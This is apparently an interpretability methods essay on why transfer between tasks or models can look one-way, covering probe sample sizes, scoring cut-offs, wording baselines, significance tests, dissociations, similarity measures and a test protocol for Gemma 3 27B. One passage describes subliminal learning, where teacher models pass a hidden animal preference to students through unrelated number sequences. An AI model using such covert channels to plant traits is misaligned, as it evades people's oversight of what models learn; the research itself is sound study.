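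A small source dataset can produce an asymmetry without any ceiling. Suppose right and wrong answers lie 2 noise units apart along the same direction in tasks A and B, and the activations have 1,000 dimensions. A probe that points from the average wrong answer to the average right one has an AUROC of about 0.91 if researchers fit it on 5,000 examples of each class, but only about 0.72 if they fit it on 100. If A has the larger dataset, transfer is about 0.91 from A to B and 0.72 from B to A. If 30 per cent of the labels in B's dataset were wrong, the 0.72 would drop to about 0.60. B's probe does equally badly on B, so researchers can detect the problem from its within-task score.

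Label balance matters when researchers report accuracy. If the classes are still 2 units apart, but half of the answers are right in A and 90 per cent are right in B, a classifier that minimises errors on B will lean towards "right".

| Classifier | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on A | 84% | 84% |
| Fitted on B | 72% | 93% |
| Always guesses "right" | 50% | 90% |

The classifiers trained on A and B both have an AUROC of 0.92 on each task, so the asymmetries in their transfer accuracy don't reflect a difference in features. Transfer looks stronger from A to B when measured by raw accuracy, which is 84 per cent from A to B and 72 per cent from B to A. It looks stronger from B to A when compared with always guessing "right", because the classifier from A does 6 points worse than that baseline on B, while the classifier from B does 22 points better on A.

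A cut-off in the scoring rule can also distort measured transfer. Siboni and Rostami use a cut-off of 0.85 for the similarity between a written answer and the reference answer. Suppose transfer raises the average similarity by 0.03 on two targets, and similarities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The share of correct answers rises from 42 to 66 per cent if the average was 0.84, but only from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent if it was 0.72. When Siboni and Rostami compared their selected mixtures with training on all seven sources, two of the eight effects were slightly negative, but all eight were positive when they scored the answers without the cut-off.

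Answer format can even make transfer look harmful. For example, a model might know 60 per cent of the answers to each of two tasks, A, which asks for a letter, and B, which asks for a sentence. Training on either task leaves this knowledge intact. But after training on A, the model answers half of B's questions with a bare letter, which the grader rejects, so its score on B falls to 30 per cent. After training on B, it answers A's questions in sentences that include the letter. The grader accepts these, so its score on A stays at 60 per cent.

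### What the wording alone can transfer

A probe may also transfer because two datasets have similar wording. To measure this, Garg fitted classifiers on short strings of letters and words from true and false statements, without using a language model, and tested them on other datasets. Their accuracy is a floor that a probe must exceed before its score is good evidence about the model's activations. The table compares these floors with published accuracies for probes on two Llama 2 models. Guessing would give 0.50.

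| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe (13B) | Probe (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Statements about cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Plain statements about cities | Negated statements about cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

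Within the number datasets, wording alone was enough for accuracies of 0.97 and 0.99, so high within-task scores there are poor evidence of a truth feature. Transfer to translations is much better evidence, because wording cannot explain the transfer in the top two rows.

In the other two rows, cues from the source predict the opposite label in the target. A statement that begins with a large number is likely to be true in the "larger than" set and false in the "smaller than" set, so the wording classifier gets every answer wrong. The 13B probe does nearly as badly and may have learned a similar cue. For cities, the wording classifier memorised city-country pairs, which have the opposite label in the negated set.

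Garg reports only one direction for each pair, so these figures don't show one-way transfer. To interpret an asymmetry, researchers need a floor in both directions. Suppose probes scored 0.85 from A to B and 0.65 from B to A, but a baseline using only wording scored 0.80 and 0.50. Transfer from B to A would then have the lower score but the larger gain over its floor, 0.15 against 0.05.

### Testing whether the directions differ

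Even without these artefacts, the difference between the two directions might be noise. Finding a significant effect in only one direction doesn't show that transfer is one-way, though researchers sometimes conclude this after comparing each effect with zero. Suppose transfer is 3 points from A to B and 1 point from B to A, each with a margin of error of 2 points. Only the first effect is clearly above zero, but the difference between them is 2 points with a margin of about 2.8, so the effects could be equal.

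When each effect in a transfer matrix is correlated with its reverse, a low correlation can reflect noise as well as asymmetry. A perfectly symmetric matrix would give a correlation of 1 without noise, but only about 0.5 if noise accounted for half of the variation. In the three settings that Siboni and Rostami studied, the correlation was 0.30, 0.29 and 0.26.

Shuffling the entries does not solve the problem. Shuffled matrices have a correlation of about zero, so comparing the real matrix with them tests whether it is more symmetric than a random one. A matrix can easily pass that test and still be less than perfectly symmetric, which is the property in question.

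The right null hypothesis is that the two effects in each pair are equal. Siboni and Rostami repeatedly resampled their training mixtures, recalculated both effects, and checked whether the 95 per cent interval for the difference included zero. If the null hypothesis were true for all 28 pairs, the interval would exclude zero for only one or two of them by chance, but on Qwen3-32B it did so for 14.

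Three of these 14 pairs involve only fixed-answer tasks and have differences below 0.3 points. Another five combine a written task with a fixed-answer task. In all five, the effect on the written task is larger, so the asymmetry may only reflect how readily each score changes. The remaining six are all the possible pairs of written tasks, and they are the best candidates for an explanation based on shared abilities.

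Sign reversals need an even stricter test, in which each effect must also differ clearly from zero. Only three of the ten apparent reversals on Qwen3-32B passed it.

### An asymmetry that reverses during training

A statistically clear asymmetry may still depend on when training stops. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied how one model can pass a preference to another through apparently unrelated data. They trained small teacher models to favour an animal, such as dogs, and had them write number sequences. They then trained student models on these sequences and measured how much the probability of "dog" rose compared with control students. The transfer here is between models instead of tasks, but it raises the same question about what a one-way result means.

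One pair consisted of Rerun1234 and Modern1234, two retrained copies of the same 160-million-parameter model. Early in the students' training, transfer was somewhat stronger from Rerun1234 to Modern1234. Between 6,250 and 12,500 training steps, the stronger direction reversed, and the gap then grew. In most other pairs, the stronger direction did not change. If one copy's features contained the other's before the students' training began, that relation was the same at every stopping point, so it cannot by itself explain the reversal.

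Tang and colleagues offer a simpler description of transfer between checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of its original training. They treat transfer as roughly a × b, where a is how well the teacher transmits a preference and b is how readily the student acquires one. Across 13 matrices, this formula, corrected for how close together the checkpoints are, predicted 90 to 97 per cent of the variation in results left out of the fit.

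Differences in a and b alone can produce asymmetric transfer. Suppose model X has a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, and model Y has a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. Transfer is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 from X to Y and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 from Y to X, regardless of which features the models share.

Transfer was extremely asymmetric when students learned from the teacher's output probabilities instead of its numbers. Checkpoints from step 2,000 passed a preference to much later ones, but the later ones passed almost nothing back. The researchers found that the ability to transmit a preference appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, before the ability to acquire one. This asymmetry seems a poor reason to conclude that either checkpoint's features contain the other's.

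### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer the structure of the mind from brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage impairs a patient's performance on task B but not on task A. B may depend on a mechanism that A does not use, or B may simply be harder. Suppose both tasks use the same mechanism, and A needs 30 per cent of its capacity while B needs 70 per cent. Damage that leaves half of the capacity will impair B and spare A.

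A second patient with the opposite impairment rules out this explanation, because no remaining amount of a single capacity could be enough for B but not for A. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, which implies that the tasks depend on at least two parts to different degrees. Orgad and colleagues found a double dissociation in language models between refusing harmful requests and producing harmful text.

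Two tasks can show a double dissociation and still share features. If A and B share one feature and each also uses a private one, damage to the private features alone would produce a double dissociation.

It does not reliably rule out nesting either, as the earlier example with features g and s shows.

| | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| g removed | 0.50 | 0.98 |
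| s removed | 0.86 | 0.76 |

A uses only feature g, while B uses both g and s. Removing s impairs only B, and removing g impairs A but barely affects B, because B can still use s. These results look like a double dissociation even though A's features are nested in B's. Researchers would need to know how much B depends on g before treating a double dissociation as evidence against nesting.

### Algebra and physics in human learners

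Human learning offers a case in which transfer was one-way although the two topics used the same mathematics. Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, taught students either about arithmetic progressions or about motion with constant acceleration. The sum of a progression with n terms is

sum = n × (first term + last term) / 2,

and the distance that a steadily accelerating object covers in time t is

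distance = t × (initial speed + final speed) / 2.

Students who had learned the algebra usually recognised that the same method would solve the physics problems, but those who had learned the physics almost never applied their method to the algebra problems.

Bassok and Holyoak attributed this to how the students had encoded the content. Algebra students learn that the quantities in a formula can stand for almost anything, whereas physics students learn the equations as facts about speed, time and distance. The physics students had learned a method that would solve the algebra problems but did not recognise that it applied. Transfer from algebra to physics also failed when Bassok and Holyoak embedded the physics problems in a discussion of motion.

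The asymmetry came from the conditions under which students applied the method, and those can change while the method stays the same. It therefore doesn't show that physics knowledge is nested, in the sense of being algebra plus physical concepts. A language model that learns a skill from narrow examples could also fail to apply it to other content. If so, training it on the same skill with more varied content should weaken the asymmetry.

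### Predicting one representation from another

A more direct way to test containment is to record two sets of features on the same inputs and try to predict each from the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define a directed similarity from representation Z₁ to representation Z₂ as

S(Z₁ → Z₂) = 1 − [smallest mean squared error in predicting Z₂ from Z₁] / [variance of Z₂].

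The score from Z₁ to Z₂ is the share of the variation in Z₂ that Z₁ can predict. If Z₁ contains everything in Z₂, this score is 1, whatever the score from Z₂ to Z₁ is.

Almudévar and Ortega combine the two directions by taking the lower score, which is sensible for measuring similarity but hides nesting. Suppose all features are independent and vary equally, and task B uses g and s.

| Features of A | Predicting A from B | Predicting B from A | Lower score |
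|---|---|---|---|
| g only (nested) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| g and a private feature (partial overlap) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lower score is the same in both cases, but the separate scores distinguish them.

The paper also defines a functional version. A small trained map converts Z₁ into the form of Z₂, and its output goes to the part of the network that normally takes Z₂ as input. The score is the network's accuracy with this connection divided by its ordinary accuracy. Across 12,459 comparisons between layers of image models, mapping Z₁ to Z₂ often gave a different score from mapping Z₂ to Z₁. The study did not include transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

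Whether one representation appears to contain another depends on which maps researchers allow between them. When Almudévar and Ortega allowed only rotations, representations looked less similar than when they also allowed stretching and other linear changes. With no restriction, the test is almost uninformative, because a network's input contains all the information in any layer that the network computes from it. A finding of containment is therefore informative only if a simple map can produce the contained representation from the other one.

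Simple maps can still succeed too easily when a network has many features. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated networks whose input was a complicated transformation of two underlying quantities. Once the networks had about 100 features, a linear probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly, even from networks with random, untrained parameters.

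They therefore propose also predicting in the opposite direction. If z is the list of underlying quantities and f is the network's list of features, reverse predictivity is

R²(reverse) = 1 − [smallest mean squared error in predicting f linearly from z] / [variance of f].

With 1,024 features, predicting z from f gave an R² of 1.000 under both training methods. Predicting f from z gave an R² of 0.99 when training penalised large parameters, 0.78 when it did not, and about 0.2 for untrained networks.

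Reverse predictivity also has a ceiling, because a z containing r independent quantities can explain no more of the variation in f than the r directions along which f varies most. If r is 2 and the top two directions account for 40 per cent of the variation, the highest possible score is 0.40, so a score of 0.30 is three quarters of the maximum.

In a test of nesting, z could be the features used for task A and f the features used for task B. A high forward score is necessary for A to be nested in B, but it is weak evidence if an untrained network scores as high. The reverse score should be lower, because B has features that A lacks. But a low reverse score is not enough to show nesting, because the untrained networks also had low reverse scores.

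### When representation and function come apart

All of these tests measure what a network represents, which may differ from what it does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for networks with two linear layers, whose output is

y = W₂ W₁ x,

where x is the input, the hidden representation is W₁x, and W₂ converts it into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but alters the hidden representation. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ but different W₂ have identical representations and do different things.

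Rescaling a hidden layer affects the two directions of prediction differently. Suppose a network performs task B using g and s, which vary equally. If we make s ten times larger in the hidden layer and its output weight ten times smaller, the network behaves exactly as before. But the share of the hidden layer's variation that g can predict falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, while the hidden layer still predicts g perfectly. A near-perfect score in the stronger direction is therefore a better sign of containment than the size of the weaker score, which means little.

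Even a perfect score does not show that B uses g. Braun and colleagues show that a hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel or ignore it. A network could therefore represent everything needed for A but perform B without using any of it.

They find one condition that ties representation more closely to function. Networks whose output is robust to small random changes in their parameters must use representations that reflect the task. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not require such representations. The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations with nonlinear networks gave similar results.

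### A protocol for one pair of tasks

The verdicts that Kumaran and colleagues studied in Gemma 3 27B would be a good test case. If their nested account is right, the features behind Gemma's verdicts on inference answers are a proper subset of those behind its verdicts on trivia answers.

1. Put both tasks in the same format, with three lettered options in random order. Keep only wrong answers, so that correctness cannot stand in for the verdict, and collect 1,000 that Gemma accepts and 1,000 that it rejects on each task. Use half of each group for fitting and half for testing.
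2. Fit probes in both directions on 125, 250 and 500 examples per class, to check that their scores have levelled off. Calculate floors in both directions from the wording alone and from an untrained copy of the network.
3. Convert each AUROC into a distance between the two classes and divide it by the distance that the target's own probe achieves. Resample the examples, refit the probes, and test whether the two shares are equal. If they are, the difference in AUROC may only mean that one target is easier.
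4. For each task, remove directions from the activations until Gemma's verdicts agree with its original ones only half the time, which is chance with balanced verdicts. Use new questions with different wording for this check. Replace the activations along each direction with values from other examples instead of zero, and compare with random directions.
5. Record the two sets of features on the same mixture of questions and predict each set from the other with a linear map. Then remove each set while Gemma performs the other task.

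The main explanations predict different outcomes in the last step.

| Test | Same features, different noise | Inference nested in trivia | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict inference features from trivia features | Near 1 | Near 1 | Clearly below 1 |
| Predict trivia features from inference features | Near 1 | Clearly below 1 | Clearly below 1 |
| Inference verdicts without the trivia features | Chance | Chance | Above chance |
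| Trivia verdicts without the inference features | Chance | Above chance | Above chance |

The third row is the most useful for telling nesting from partial overlap, because it shows whether inference has any features of its own. Suppose inference has one such feature, and accepted and rejected answers lie 1 noise unit apart along it. If researchers removed all the trivia features and then trained a new probe for inference verdicts, it would score 0.76, compared with 0.50 under nesting. With 500 test examples of each verdict, the sampling error would be about 0.015, so the two cases would be easy to distinguish.

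A probe might still pick up some quirk of the questions, so the test should use Gemma's own verdicts. If removing every feature that Gemma's trivia verdicts depend on left its inference verdicts well above chance, the nested account would be wrong for this pair, however one-sided the transfer between probes.
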